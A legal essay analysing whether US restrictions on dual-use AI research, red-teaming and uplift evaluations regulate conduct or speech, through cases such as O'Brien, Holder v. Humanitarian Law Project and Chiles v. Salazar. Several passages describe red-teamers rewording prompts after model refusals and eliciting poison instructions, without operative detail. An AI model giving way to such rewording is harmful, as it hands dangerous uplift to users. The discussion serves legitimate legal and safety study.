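# Do restrictions on dual-use AI research and red-teaming regulate conduct or speech?

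## What is being restricted, and why the label matters

Governments restrict research that could help someone cause mass harm. They ban certain experiments, attach conditions to grants, control who may receive technical information and, less often, try to keep findings out of print. In the United States, such rules can conflict with the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. How closely a judge examines a rule depends largely on whether the judge classifies it as regulating conduct or speech. Judges will usually uphold a regulation of conduct on almost any reasonable ground, but the government may have to prove that a regulation of speech serves a compelling purpose and that no less restrictive rule would work.

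Scientific research is hard to classify as either conduct or speech because it involves both, often in close succession. AI research is even harder to classify because a person tests a language model by typing sentences into it and reading its replies.

### The research at issue

*Dual-use research* has a legitimate purpose, but others could use its results to cause serious harm. *Science as Speech* (Ram, 2017) gives a well-known example. Teams in the United States and the Netherlands made strains of H5N1 bird flu that spread easily among ferrets, which catch the same flu viruses as people. The work could help health agencies recognise a dangerous strain in the wild, but it could also help someone build one. In December 2011, a US federal advisory board asked the journals *Nature* and *Science* to leave out some experimental details and mutation data. The board later withdrew its request,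 and both journals published the work in full.

*Red-teaming* means deliberately probing an AI system to find out what harmful things a person can make it do. Practitioners use the word loosely. In *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of people who do this work, staff at outside contractors called it adversarial simulation aimed at technical risks, while a risk manager compared it to content moderation done in advance. Red-teaming can itself be dual-use research. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026), researchers ran simulated attacks on five models that anyone can download, and one output explained how to make the poison ricin in usable technical detail. The researchers printed enough of it to show that the detail was there, cut the text before the operative steps, and did not release the raw collection of attacks and responses to the public.

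An *uplift evaluation* measures how much an AI model improves a person's ability to do something dangerous, compared with other resources. In a simple version, twenty people with no laboratory training attempt a task with a search engine, twenty more attempt it with a search engine and the model, and the evaluators compare how many in each group succeed. Such tests address what the Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* calls barrier reduction, meaning that language models can help a beginner search the literature, reason through a protocol and fix what went wrong, which used to take years of experience. The report also describes access to laboratories, equipment and trained staff as a remaining, though weakening, obstacle, so there is reason to test people in a laboratory as well as on paper.

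### A running example

Suppose a team at a private American university wants to know whether a commercial language model could help a beginner produce a dangerous virus. The project has five steps.

1. **Writing test questions.** A virologist drafts a hundred questions about growing and handling the pathogen, with correct answers. The product is text, but a reader could also use parts of it as instructions.
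2. **Querying the model.** The team types in the questions and rewords them when the model refuses. Every exchange consists of words. It is also the use of somebody else's computer system, under terms that may forbid this very use.
3. **Running a laboratory trial.** Novices try to carry out the relevant techniques on a harmless stand-in organism, some with the model's help and some without. They handle cultures and equipment, which is plainly conduct. They also read instructions, ask for advice and record what they learn.
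4. **Sharing results with a foreign colleague.** The team explains its findings to a researcher who is not an American citizen. This is a conversation between scientists, and export law may treat it as the transfer of a controlled item.
5. **Publishing a paper.** Publication looks like speech of the most familiar kind, except that officials may worry about what readers will do with it.

A legislature could intervene at any of these points. The government's lawyer would describe the act, the team's lawyer would describe the words, and both descriptions would be true. Fully classifying such an evaluation requires the tests that courts use to separate conduct from speech, but this report first explains the vocabulary judges use to argue about it.

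### Coverage, protection and content

Lawyers distinguish *coverage* from *protection*. An activity is covered if the First Amendment applies to it at all, and protected if the speaker wins after a court weighs the government's reasons. Burglary is not covered, so a burglar cannot demand that the state justify its law under free-speech standards. A newspaper article is covered, but its publisher may still lose a libel suit over it. Ram explains that courts ordinarily place "nonexpressive conduct" outside the First Amendment. That approach would also exclude the novices' work with cultures, a result Ram disputes.

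When free-speech law covers an activity, judges look at how the rule picks out its target. A *content-based* rule applies because of what someone says, for example a ban on publishing methods for growing a listed virus. A *viewpoint-based* rule goes further and depends on which side of a question the speaker takes. An example would be a state rule that let researchers report that a model gave novices no help but punished them for reporting that it did. A *content-neutral* rule applies whatever the message is, such as a rule that closes a university building to everyone at midnight. Some rules do not target speech but still hinder it, as when a safety inspector shuts a laboratory and so delays a paper. Lawyers call that effect an *incidental burden* on speech.

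### Three levels of scrutiny

These distinctions determine how much justification a court will demand from the government. The official summary of *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton*, a 2025 U.S. Supreme Court case about age checks on pornographic websites, describes three levels of review. Laws that target protected speech because of what it communicates must pass *strict scrutiny*. Laws that burden protected speech only incidentally get *intermediate scrutiny*. Laws that restrict only unprotected speech, such as obscenity, get *rational-basis review*, and so do ordinary laws about conduct that does not involve speech.

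In practice, the Supreme Court has been inconsistent in reviewing laws that mainly regulate conduct and only incidentally burden speech. It has sometimes applied intermediate scrutiny and sometimes something close to rational-basis review, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites*. Much of the law on research falls into this category.

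An invented statute shows how much depends on the level. It reads, "No person may test whether an AI model helps untrained people to produce a listed pathogen," and the team from the running example sues.

Under **rational-basis review** the team almost certainly loses. The statute needs only a reasonable connection to a legitimate aim, and preventing biological attacks is one. Legislators could reasonably fear that the trial itself will train someone dangerous, and they need no data to support that fear. In ordinary rational-basis cases, the challenger must rule out every reason that could conceivably support the law (*FCC v. Beach Communications*, 1993). Showing that its tests make models safer would not help the team, because a law can survive this review even if it is unwise.

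Under **intermediate scrutiny**, the burden moves to the government, and the outcome is open. The statute survives if it advances important interests "unrelated to the suppression of free speech" without burdening substantially more speech than necessary, according to *Paxton* as quoted in Hogan Lovells' *Supreme Court sets new standards for restricting online adult sexual content*. Biosecurity is clearly an important interest, so the dispute will be over the other two requirements. Preventing a laboratory spill has nothing to do with speech, but controlling what the novices read on the screen looks a good deal like suppressing information. The team will also point to narrower measures, such as screening the participants or requiring harmless organisms. In *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), a case about protest near abortion clinics, the Court required the government to show that measures less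 burdensome to speech would fail, not merely that a ban was more convenient.

Under **strict scrutiny** the government must prove that the statute is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Preventing a pandemic is surely compelling, but narrow tailoring would be harder to prove. The state would have to explain why it bans tests that involve no dangerous material, and why it bans tests with an AI model but allows a textbook or microbiology course that covers the same techniques. Governments seldom meet this standard, but in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) the Court applied demanding review to a ban on giving expert advice to foreign terrorist organisations, and upheld it. The interest there was also national security, so a state defending a biosecurity law would rely on that case.

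Real statutes have gone through the same sequence. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) concerned a Colorado law that bars licensed counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. Kaley Chiles, a counsellor, treats her clients only by talking with them. Her regional federal appeals court classed the law as a regulation of professional conduct, applied rational-basis review and sided with Colorado. Another appeals court had applied intermediate scrutiny to a similar New Jersey law in 2014. The Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that both standards were too weak for a law that, as applied to Chiles, permitted some views and forbade others. It sent the case back for more rigorous review.

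Over twelve years, judges applied very different standards to one type of ban, mainly because they disagreed about whether talk therapy is treatment or speech. The majority also held that a legislature cannot settle the question by calling something conduct in the statute.

### Permission in advance, and challenges to part of a law

The timing of a restriction also matters. A *prior restraint* stops speech before it occurs, typically through a court order against publication or a rule that requires an official's permission. Punishment after the fact leaves the speaker free to publish and face the consequences, so the public can see the material. Under a prior restraint, the public may never learn what it missed. Judges are therefore hostile to prior restraint. Ram quotes a federal court that, in a 1979 case about an article on the hydrogen bomb, wrote of a "heavy presumption against its constitutional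 validity".

If a judge ordered the team to withhold its paper, that would be a prior restraint. The advisory board's request to the two journals over H5N1 was not strictly one, because the editors were free to refuse. Licensing schemes for AI are harder to classify. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) raises the question of whether limits on training a model, releasing it openly or providing access through an API (the channel through which outside programs send it queries) could count as prior restraints. They could only if the First Amendment covers those activities. A licence requirement for storing anthrax, for example, is not a prior restraint, because the First Amendment does not cover storing anthrax. The paper describes the status of software as unsettled, and coverage may differ for different parts of a model.

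A challenger must also decide how much of a law to attack. In a *facial challenge*, the challenger asks the court to strike the law down as written. This is difficult because, in a speech case, the challenger generally has to show that the law's unconstitutional applications are substantial relative to its legitimate ones. In an *as-applied challenge*, the challenger asks only that the government stop enforcing the law in one situation. Chiles brought an as-applied challenge. She accepted that Colorado could ban physical interventions such as electric shocks and objected only to applying the law to conversation.

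This suits research well, because a project that mixes words and acts can be split. The team could concede that the state may regulate the laboratory trial and challenge the invented statute only where it bans writing questions or putting them to a model. It might win on those steps and lose on the trial, and the statute would remain in force. For the same reason, a finding that a law "regulates conduct" in most cases does not settle whether it does so in a particular case.

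### Governments and companies

The First Amendment restrains Congress, federal agencies, the states and public bodies such as state universities, but not private companies. Lawyers call this the *state-action requirement*. It matters for AI because many of the rules a red-teamer meets are a company's own. The Belfer Center describes safeguards for the most advanced models as mostly voluntary, relying on company red-teaming and use policies in the absence of a comprehensive federal regime.

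So if the developer suspends the team's account for asking about pathogens, the team has no First Amendment claim against the developer, however useful the research was. But the First Amendment can apply if a prosecutor charges the team with a crime for getting around the suspension, or if an official pressures the developer to cut off a critic's access, because both are government actors.

A civil lawsuit between the two private parties is less clear-cut. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), a newspaper had broken a promise to keep a source's name secret. The Supreme Court treated a state court's enforcement of the promise as state action, but held that the First Amendment did not bar enforcement because the legal rule applied to everyone and the newspaper had taken on the obligation itself. Similar reasoning would apply to a researcher who accepted a developer's terms of use.

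### No settled right to do research

None of these doctrines establishes whether research itself has constitutional protection. *Democracy, individual rights and the regulation of science* (2009) reported that the Supreme Court had never squarely addressed whether there is a constitutional right to conduct scientific research, and that there was little authority even on the right to communicate results. Communication is the easier case. An encyclopedia article, *Science, Technology, and the Constitution*, concludes that scientific communication most likely gets the same protection as other speech, and notes that the Supreme Court has referred to it in passing as though it did. Those remarks were not rulings, and they don't address whether conducting an experiment is protected.

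No later Supreme Court decision appears to have closed the gap. *Chiles* was about counselling. A university scientist might rely on the related idea of academic freedom, but the Court has not discussed that idea's constitutional status in nearly twenty years, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Speech-Related Conditions on Federal Funding in the University Context*.

Lower courts, meanwhile, have faced only parts of the question. In 2026 an association of researchers who study social media sued over a federal policy of denying visas to foreigners who do such work, or deporting them. *Dispatch from the Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (Radsch, 2026) reports that the government's lawyer argued at the hearing that the case concerned the researchers' actions, not their speech. The judge suspended the policy in July, finding that it probably discriminated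 by viewpoint, according to *Trump Cannot Use Immigration Law to Silence Technology Researchers* (Tagliasacchi and Snyder, 2026). Both accounts come from people with ties to the plaintiff, since Radsch belongs to the association, and Tagliasacchi and Snyder worked at the institute that represented it. The ruling is also preliminary and comes from a trial court, so it binds no other judge. It concerned people who collect data and publish reports about platforms, which is very different from running a laboratory trial with novices.

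## How courts tell a rule about conduct from a rule about speech

Officials who want lenient review usually begin by calling their rule a regulation of conduct, as the government's lawyer did in the visa case. Judges do not have to accept that description. They look at what the challenger did and why the law applies to it, and they ask roughly these questions:

1. Does the activity communicate anything? If it does not, free-speech law normally drops out and the rule needs only a rational basis.
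2. If it does communicate, does the rule apply because of the message, or because of some other effect such as fire or noise? A rule about another effect gets intermediate scrutiny. A rule that applies because of the message normally gets strict scrutiny.
3. Is the speech part of a separate crime? If so, the government may punish the speech along with the crime, even though a prosecutor has to point to the speaker's words.

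No Supreme Court opinion sets out this whole sequence, which is reconstructed from cases that span 77 years and involve, among other things, an ice plant, a burnt draft card, an adult bookshop and pharmacy records. Judges skip or merge questions, so the sequence is a better guide to the arguments than to the result.

### Does the activity communicate?

Words almost always count as communication, but it is harder to tell when an act does. The leading case on acts is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. O'Brien* (1968). David O'Brien burned his draft registration card in front of a crowd and argued that this was "symbolic speech". The Court rejected the view that an act becomes speech whenever the person doing it means to express an idea. But it assumed that burning the card communicated enough to bring in the First Amendment, and decided the case on other grounds.

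Later cases narrowed the question. In *Spence v. Washington* (1974), about a student who taped a peace symbol to an American flag, the Court considered whether he meant to convey a particular message and whether people who saw the flag would probably understand it. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), law schools had kept military recruiters at a distance to protest the military's policy on gay service members. The Court held that keeping them away was not expressive in itself, because a student who saw recruiters interviewing off campus would not know the reason unless someone explained it. The same reasoning would weaken the free-speech claim of a scientist who grows a dangerous culture to show how easy it is, because an observer would not know the purpose without being told.

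Information can count as speech even if it expresses no opinion. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court considered a Vermont law that barred pharmacies from selling records of a doctor's prescriptions for use in marketing, and barred drug companies from using those records to market drugs, unless the doctor consented. Vermont argued that it was regulating the use of a commodity. The Court replied that "the creation and dissemination of information are speech" and struck down the law by six votes to three.

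That sentence is probably the most useful one in these cases for a research team, because it suggests that a bare table of test results can be speech. But the justices found only a strong argument that the records were speech, and they saw no need to consider Vermont's request for an exception, because the law singled out one use of the information and one group of users. They were also discussing records that pharmacies already held, not the laboratory work that produces new information.

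The main precedent for activity that communicates nothing is *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986). A New York law let officials close buildings used for prostitution, and a county tried to close an adult bookshop after a deputy sheriff reported sexual activity there. New York's highest court applied *O'Brien* because it thought closure would burden bookselling. The Supreme Court reversed, reasoning that prostitution expressed nothing and that selling books in the same building did not protect it. By the same logic, a laboratory that breaks safety rules cannot resist closure by arguing that its staff write papers.

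The First Amendment can apply even to a rule about activity that expresses nothing, if the rule places "a disproportionate burden" on people engaged in protected expression. The U.S. Supreme Court reiterated this in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), a case about the forced sale of a video app. In *Minneapolis Star* (1983), for example, the Court struck down a Minnesota tax on paper and ink that fell mostly on a few large newspapers. A biosafety fee charged only to laboratories that publish would look suspicious for the same reason, though a fee on every laboratory would raise no such problem.

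### Does the rule apply because of the message?

Suppose the activity does communicate. Under *O'Brien*, the government may still restrict it if the rule meets four conditions:

- The rule is within the government's constitutional power.
- It furthers an important or substantial interest.
- That interest is unrelated to suppressing free expression.
- The incidental restriction on speech is no greater than is essential to that interest.

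The U.S. Supreme Court found that the ban on destroying draft cards met all four requirements. Congress has broad power to raise armies. The cards proved that a man had registered, and they helped him and his draft board communicate. A missing card caused the same trouble whether its owner had burned it in protest or lost it by accident, so the harm did not depend on O'Brien's message.

Courts distinguish rules about conduct from rules about speech by asking whether the government's interest is unrelated to expression. If the interest lies in the message itself, *O'Brien* no longer applies and review becomes stricter. In *Texas v. Johnson* (1989), a man had been convicted for burning an American flag at a political protest. Texas wanted to preserve the flag as a symbol of national unity, and burning a flag threatens that interest only through what it communicates, so the Court applied the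 stricter review and overturned his conviction. Texas could easily have enforced a general ban on outdoor fires against him.

Judges deciding whether a rule is content-based start with its text. A rule with neutral wording still counts as content-based if the government cannot justify it without referring to what people say, or adopted it out of disagreement with their message. In *TikTok*, the U.S. Supreme Court added a practical check of whether speakers could avoid the burden by changing what they said. For example, a limit on stored virus applies to a virologist whatever she writes, but she could escape a ban on publishing growth methods by cutting a paragraph from her paper.

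Judges are reluctant to search for a hidden motive behind a law. O'Brien argued that Congress's real aim was to silence protesters, but the Court refused to strike down an otherwise valid law on that ground. That refusal is in some tension with the principle that a rule is content-based if the government adopted it because it disagreed with a message. In practice, a challenger does better with evidence from the law's wording and official justification than with a few angry speeches by legislators.

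Some laws regulate conduct in most cases but reach speech in the case before the court. The U.S. Supreme Court considered such a law in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). The federal law makes it a crime to give foreign terrorist organisations "material support", which includes money, weapons and explosives, but also training and expert advice. The plaintiffs wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) how to use international law to settle disputes peacefully and how to petition the United Nations.

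The government argued that the law regulated conduct and that *O'Brien* should apply. The Court disagreed because in this case communicating a message triggered the law. Whether the plaintiffs broke it depended on what they told the PKK. The law made it a crime to give advice that drew on specialised knowledge, but not to share general knowledge. A rule about expert help with pathogens would probably draw the same line, which would make it content-based for the same reason.

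The plaintiffs still lost, 6–3. The majority accepted the judgement of Congress and the executive that help with a terrorist group's peaceful work also furthers its violence. It reasoned that a group could use legal training as part of a wider strategy, or divert money it had learned to raise. The majority said it deferred to the government's view of the facts, not to the government's reading of the First Amendment. It also relied on the law's limits. The law left people free to join the PKK or to argue for its cause independently, and covered only speech to such groups, under their direction or in coordination with them.

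On the day *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* was decided in 2010, a Volokh Conspiracy blog post of the same name predicted that parts of the opinion would help future free-speech claimants, although the claimants in that case had lost. Nearly sixteen years later, the majority in *Chiles* relied on the case in support of a free-speech claimant. It also described the review in *Humanitarian Law Project* as strict scrutiny, whereas the 2010 opinion had used the phrase "a more demanding standard" than the one in *O'Brien*.

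### Is the speech part of a crime?

A person can commit many crimes mainly by talking, such as agreeing to fix prices, ordering a robbery, or offering illegal goods for sale. Prosecutors prove such crimes by quoting the defendant, but courts do not apply strict scrutiny to the laws against them.

The precedent behind this is *Giboney v. Empire Storage & Ice Co.* (1949). Members of an ice pedlars' union in Kansas City picketed a wholesaler's plant after the company refused to stop supplying pedlars who had not joined. The company would have broken Missouri's law against restraints of trade by agreeing. The picketing was peaceful, but the Supreme Court unanimously upheld an order to stop it because its immediate purpose was to make the company break that law.

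The *Giboney* exception for speech integral to a crime would override the First Amendment if a legislature could create the necessary crime simply by banning the speech. A state could outlaw lectures on virology and then declare each lecture integral to the crime of lecturing on virology. In *Chiles*, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument by requiring a close causal connection between the speech and separately unlawful conduct. A supplier who tells a buyer how to smuggle a virus past customs meets that requirement, because smuggling the virus is a crime whether or not anyone talks about it.

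### Chiles v. Salazar

Colorado bans licensed counsellors from giving minors conversion therapy, and a counsellor who does so can face a fine, probation or the loss of her licence. The state argued that the law regulated treatment and affected speech only incidentally, because it banned the therapy in every form, whether a therapist used electric shocks or only words. Colorado could cite *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), in which the Supreme Court had said that states may regulate professional conduct even though that conduct incidentally involves speech.

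Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for eight justices, first rejected the argument on the facts. Since Chiles only talks with her clients, calling her words a "therapeutic modality" did not turn them into conduct. The law also discriminated by viewpoint, because it let her help a client accept a gay identity but not help one who wanted to change it.

He then explained that a law burdens speech incidentally if it restricts speech only because the speech is integral to unlawful conduct, as in *Giboney*, or restricts expressive conduct for reasons unrelated to its content, as when a fire ban stops someone from burning a flag. Colorado's law did neither. Chiles's clients could lawfully try to make the changes they wanted, and the state conceded that an unlicensed life coach could give them the same advice. Colorado had assumed that a burden is incidental if most of a law's applications involve conduct,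 but the majority considered that proportion irrelevant. The majority also worried that a government could use Colorado's reasoning to relabel teaching and protesting as conduct, since they are activities too.

Colorado's fallback was history. States have long licensed doctors, required them to tell patients about the risks of a procedure, and let injured patients sue for malpractice. The majority found that none of these traditions fitted:

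| Tradition | Why it did not save Colorado's law |
|---|---|
| Licensing | Licensing laws traditionally set the qualifications for entering a profession, not the opinions its members may express. The first state bill to license counsellors dates only from 1976. |
| Informed consent | The duty to inform accompanies a physical procedure that would be an assault without the patient's agreement, and it usually requires only uncontroversial facts. |
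| Malpractice | A patient has to prove that a breach of duty caused an injury. Colorado could punish a counsellor without proof that she had harmed anyone. |

The Court reversed the decision denying Chiles a preliminary injunction (an order to stop enforcement while the case continues), but it did not strike the law down. It left the lower courts to apply "sufficiently rigorous" scrutiny. Howe (2026), in *Supreme Court sides with therapist in challenge to Colorado's ban*, reads that as strict scrutiny and as a strong hint that the law will fail. This seems right, since the majority ruled out both lower standards and wrote that governments must nearly always avoid viewpoint discrimination.

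Justice Elena Kagan joined the majority but wrote separately, with Justice Sonia Sotomayor, about laws that restrict speech based on its content but not its viewpoint. She called the constitutionality of such a law "a different and more difficult question". In her view, courts should apply strict scrutiny when there is a realistic possibility that officials are suppressing ideas. When there is no such possibility, the Court has often relaxed its review, as it did in a 2024 trademark case. She thought many rules about what doctors and counsellors say to patients might qualify for relaxed review, because medical care usually involves talking and rules about care will often refer to what the practitioner says.

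Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the only dissenter, would have looked at the state's objective. If a legislature restricts words used as treatment in the course of regulating medical treatment, she would call the burden on speech incidental and apply lenient review. She thought it made no sense for a state's power to depend on whether a practitioner does harm with a scalpel or by talking. She also thought viewpoint neutrality could not work in medicine, where standards of care exist to prefer one approach over another. A state may surely forbid a dietician to tell an anorexic patient to eat less, even though that rule favors one viewpoint.

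Jackson's dietician example is a serious problem for the majority, which gave no detailed account of how such rules survive. Her approach also has a weakness, since nearly every censor can name an objective other than censorship. She answered that a court could examine whether the rule reflected a real medical consensus and belonged to a long tradition of similar regulation. That check would be hard to apply to evaluations of AI models, which have no comparable tradition of regulation and no settled standard of care.

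#### What changes for expert advice

After *Chiles*, a state cannot get rational-basis review for a restriction on advice just by placing it in a licensing law. Suppose a state's licensing law let biosecurity consultants tell an AI developer that a model was too dangerous to release but punished them for advising that it was safe. That would now plainly be viewpoint discrimination, though before 2026 some federal appeals courts might have called it a regulation of professional conduct.

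Suppose instead that the state forbade consultants to give clients *any* advice on making a listed virus more transmissible. This rule depends on content but does not favor a viewpoint. Under the majority's general rule, strict scrutiny applies. Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson might accept a milder test, but the other six justices did not endorse that approach. Even on Kagan's view, the state would have to show that it was not suppressing ideas, and scientists publicly disagree about whether anyone should do such experiments.

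A state may still ban physical acts, require a degree or an examination before someone practises, and punish fraud. But M. Gregg Bloche, a health-law professor at Georgetown, argues in Bloomberg Government's *Conversion Therapy Ruling Radically Upends Professional Standards* (2026) that doctors who tell patients that vaccines cause autism may now escape both professional discipline and malpractice liability. His worry about discipline is the stronger one. The majority treated malpractice claims differently because the patient has to prove injury, and a licensing board can often act without that proof. Den Haese, in *The First Amendment in Therapy*, is more cautious and expects lower courts to keep working out the boundary, including for doctors and lawyers.

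### National security under intermediate scrutiny

In *Humanitarian Law Project*, the Court deferred to the government under demanding review. *TikTok* shows that the Court can defer much further when the government has a reason unrelated to content. Congress had made it unlawful to distribute or maintain TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, gave up control. The government argued that China might obtain personal data about the app's 170 million American users and might secretly alter what they saw.

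The U.S. Supreme Court relied on the government's concern about data collection, which does not depend on what anyone posts, so it applied no more than intermediate scrutiny. The company objected that China was unlikely to demand the data because it had better ways to spy. The Court did not require proof that China had demanded the data or would do so. It was enough that the government had drawn a reasonable inference from substantial evidence, in a field where information is hard to get. The company also proposed milder measures, such as disclosure requirements and limits on data sharing. The Court let Congress choose a stronger one, because a rule can survive intermediate scrutiny even if a less restrictive alternative would also work adequately.

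The decision rests on several assumptions:

- The Court only assumed that the First Amendment applied. It had never treated a rule about who controls a company as a direct regulation of expression, and it admitted that it had no clear framework for rules that burden speakers disproportionately. Sotomayor wrote separately that the law plainly did require First Amendment review.
- It also assumed, for the sake of argument, that the fear of secret manipulation was a content-based reason. It then found that Congress would have passed the law because of the data alone, and so did not decide which standard applies when a law has both kinds of justification.

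Gorsuch agreed with the result but had "serious reservations" about calling the law content-neutral. The Court ruled a week after hearing argument and stressed that its holding was narrow. *TikTok* is therefore good authority for deference to security judgements but weak on what counts as speech.

A government that restricts foreign access to an AI laboratory could rely on *TikTok* if its reason were the theft of personal data. Relying on the case would be harder if the government feared that foreign readers might learn how to grow a virus, because the harm would then come from what they learned, and the government could not justify its rule without referring to content.

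### A worked example: the vial and the lecture

Consider an invented statute that reads, "No person may knowingly assist the making of a listed pathogen." Prosecutors use it against two people.

In the first case, a technician mails a vial of a listed virus to a private buyer. Mailing a vial communicates nothing, so rational-basis review applies and the state wins. If she said she sent it to protest lax biosecurity, that argument would probably fail under *Rumsfeld v. FAIR*, because nobody who saw the parcel would understand the protest. Even if a judge accepted that she was expressing something, the statute would pass the *O'Brien* test, because the virus would be just as dangerous without the message. If she also emailed the buyer instructions for thawing the sample, the state could probably punish the email under *Giboney*, because it helped complete an illegal transfer.

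The second is a virologist who gives a public lecture on how researchers made a flu virus spread between ferrets. Her lecture is speech, and the prosecutor has to rely on what she said, since a lecture on the history of smallpox would have broken no law. The statute is therefore content-based as applied to her, as the material-support law was in *Humanitarian Law Project*. Under *Chiles*, the state cannot avoid that conclusion by arguing that the law is about assistance and that most assistance is physical. *Giboney* does not help the state either if no one in the audience is making the virus and the lecture is the only alleged offence.

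A court would apply strict scrutiny unless the state could fit the lecture into a separate doctrine on incitement or instructions for crime. The judge would give weight to the government's assessment of the danger, but the state would have to explain why it could not control virus samples and laboratory supplies instead. The material-support law survived partly because it covered only speech connected to designated groups and left independent speakers alone, whereas a restriction on the lecture would have no such limit. Even Jackson's dissent would be of little help to the state, because she wanted lenient review only for words used in treating a patient, which she distinguished from giving speeches and writing papers.

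The result changes if the virologist privately coaches someone she knows is growing the virus for an attack. Her advice is then part of a separate crime, and the state may punish it even if she repeats her lecture word for word.

A judge might avoid the constitutional problem by reading "assist" narrowly. In *United States v. Hansen* (2023), the Supreme Court considered a law against encouraging illegal immigration that, read most broadly, covered a great deal of ordinary speech. The Court upheld the law by reading it to cover only people who intentionally solicit or facilitate particular unlawful acts. If read similarly, the invented statute would still cover the technician and the private coach, but not the virologist's lecture.

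## Whether carrying out research is itself protected

A virologist who lectures on how a flu virus came to spread between ferrets is clearly engaging in speech, but it is much less clear that she was exercising a First Amendment right when she infected the ferrets. If she was not, a state that could not stop her lecture could still ban the experiment on almost any reasonable ground, which would prevent her from getting any results to report.

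When Keane wrote *The Case Against Blanket First Amendment Protection of Scientific Research* in 2006, many commentators thought the First Amendment obviously protected cloning, stem cell research and even bioweapons research. Keane's example was California, where voters had created a state constitutional right to do stem cell research in 2004. A state right cannot protect scientists from a federal ban, so they would need a right in the US Constitution. Some scholars have looked for one in the guarantee of due process, but most attention has gone to the Free Speech Clause.

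### The experiment as a message

One theory treats an experiment as expressive conduct, like burning a flag. Matthew Hsu made a similar argument about human cloning in a 1999 student article, asking in its title whether a ban would restrict "symbolic speech".

Some experiments persuade people. In 1984 Barry Marshall, an Australian doctor, drank a culture of bacteria to show that they inflame the stomach. A red-teamer who gets a model to explain a poison live on a conference stage wants the audience to conclude that the model's safeguards fail, and the audience will probably understand that without being told. She seems to meet both parts of the test in *Spence*, the peace-symbol case.

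Ram objects that most experiments have no audience. Often the only "viewer" is the research material, and the scientist is receiving information rather than conveying it. Outsiders learn what an experiment meant when someone explains it, and even Marshall had to write a paper to explain his. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR*, the Supreme Court treated the need for such explanation as strong evidence that the law schools' conduct was not inherently expressive. Ram accepts that free-speech law may protect what researchers say to each other and to their participants, but she thinks it would be arbitrary to protect a virologist who works with colleagues and not one who works alone.

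The theory would also add very little protection for ordinary laboratory work. Even if growing a virus were expressive, a rule meant to prevent its escape would pass the *O'Brien* test. The red-teamer on stage, however, might successfully challenge a rule aimed at embarrassing demonstrations.

### The experiment as the first stage of publishing

John Robertson made a better argument in *The Scientist's Right to Research* (1978). Courts protect writing and printing because nobody can publish without them. Robertson reasoned that the protection must also cover research, because scientists cannot publish results without first obtaining them. Otherwise a state could let everyone publish uplift results while forbidding anyone to produce them. The Supreme Court has sometimes guarded against this kind of evasion. It struck down Minnesota's tax on paper and ink, and in *Citizens United* (2010) it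 said that laws meant to suppress speech may operate at different points in the speech process.

Robertson distinguished the end of research, the question a scientist chooses, from the means used to answer it. He thought the right to use a particular means was weaker, and that it ended where the work would cause "direct, substantial harm to the cognizable interests of others". On his view, a state could require consent forms and a safe laboratory for the novices in the running example, but it would struggle to forbid the team from pursuing its question.

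It is hard to say where this protection should end, since almost anything a person does might lead to speech. Ram gives the example of someone who bakes a cake to blog about it. The Supreme Court raised the same objection in *Zemel v. Rusk* (1965). Louis Zemel wanted to visit Cuba to learn about conditions there, but the State Department would not clear his passport for the trip. The Court replied that few restrictions on action "could not be clothed by ingenious argument in the garb of decreased data flow". It gave the example of a ban on entering the White House without permission, which also reduces what citizens can learn about their government.

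*Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972) is more ambiguous. Reporters argued that they should not have to reveal confidential sources to grand juries. The Court conceded that press freedom "could be eviscerated" without some protection for seeking out news, but ruled against them. One of its reasons was that it doubted it could confine such a privilege to the press, because lecturers, pollsters, novelists and academic researchers also inform the public. This is awkward for scientists, because the Court treated their possible claim to the right as a reason not to recognise it.

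Robertson answered that science and journalism deserve special treatment because they produce knowledge relevant to many public and private decisions. Ram replies that judges would then have to rank protected speech by its worth, which they mostly refuse to do. She is right about that, but the distinction between ends and means provides part of the limit she finds missing. Under that distinction, the baker would have a serious claim only against a law aimed at what she hoped to find out, and such laws are rare.

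Ram also points out that reporters usually want information that somebody already holds and may have good reason to keep secret. Natural scientists mostly look for facts that nobody knows yet, so nobody's privacy is at stake. A scientist studying a virus therefore has a stronger claim to protection than a reporter does. The argument is weaker for research on a commercial AI model, because a company owns the system and may already know how it behaves.

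### Recording and sampling

Since 2011, several federal appeals courts have been more receptive to people who gather information by recording it. In *Glik v. Cunniffe* (2011), Boston police had arrested a man for filming an arrest on his phone, and the court held that he had a First Amendment right to film officers working in public. *ACLU v. Alvarez* (2012) concerned an Illinois law that made it a crime to record a conversation without everyone's consent, even when the speakers were police officers on duty in public. The court reasoned, much as Robertson does, that the right to publish a recording would mean little if the state could ban making one.

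*Western Watersheds Project v. Michael* (2017), from the federal appeals court that covers Wyoming, is the case closest to scientific research. Wyoming had imposed extra penalties on people who crossed private land without permission and then collected "resource data", which included data about water, soil, vegetation and wildlife, even if they collected it on public land nearby. Wyoming argued that this was a trespass law. The court relied on *Sorrell*'s statement that creating information is speech, and held that the First Amendment covered collecting data on the public land. It left the trial court to decide the level of scrutiny, and the trial court struck the provisions down in 2018.

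The Supreme Court has not overruled *Zemel* or *Branzburg*, so a lawyer has to explain how these cases fit together. I would look first at what triggers each law. The passport rule applied to everyone who wanted to go to Cuba, whether for research or for a vacation. Wyoming's extra penalties applied only to people who gathered data, so a hiker who took the same route without gathering any faced only ordinary trespass law.

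The second difference is what the activity produces. A camera makes a communicable record when it is used, but growing a virus produces no such record until the researcher writes something down. *Western Watersheds* doesn't remove that difference. Under Wyoming's definition, people "collected" data only if they also recorded where they collected it, so the court did not have to decide whether taking a sample of river water without recording anything is speech.

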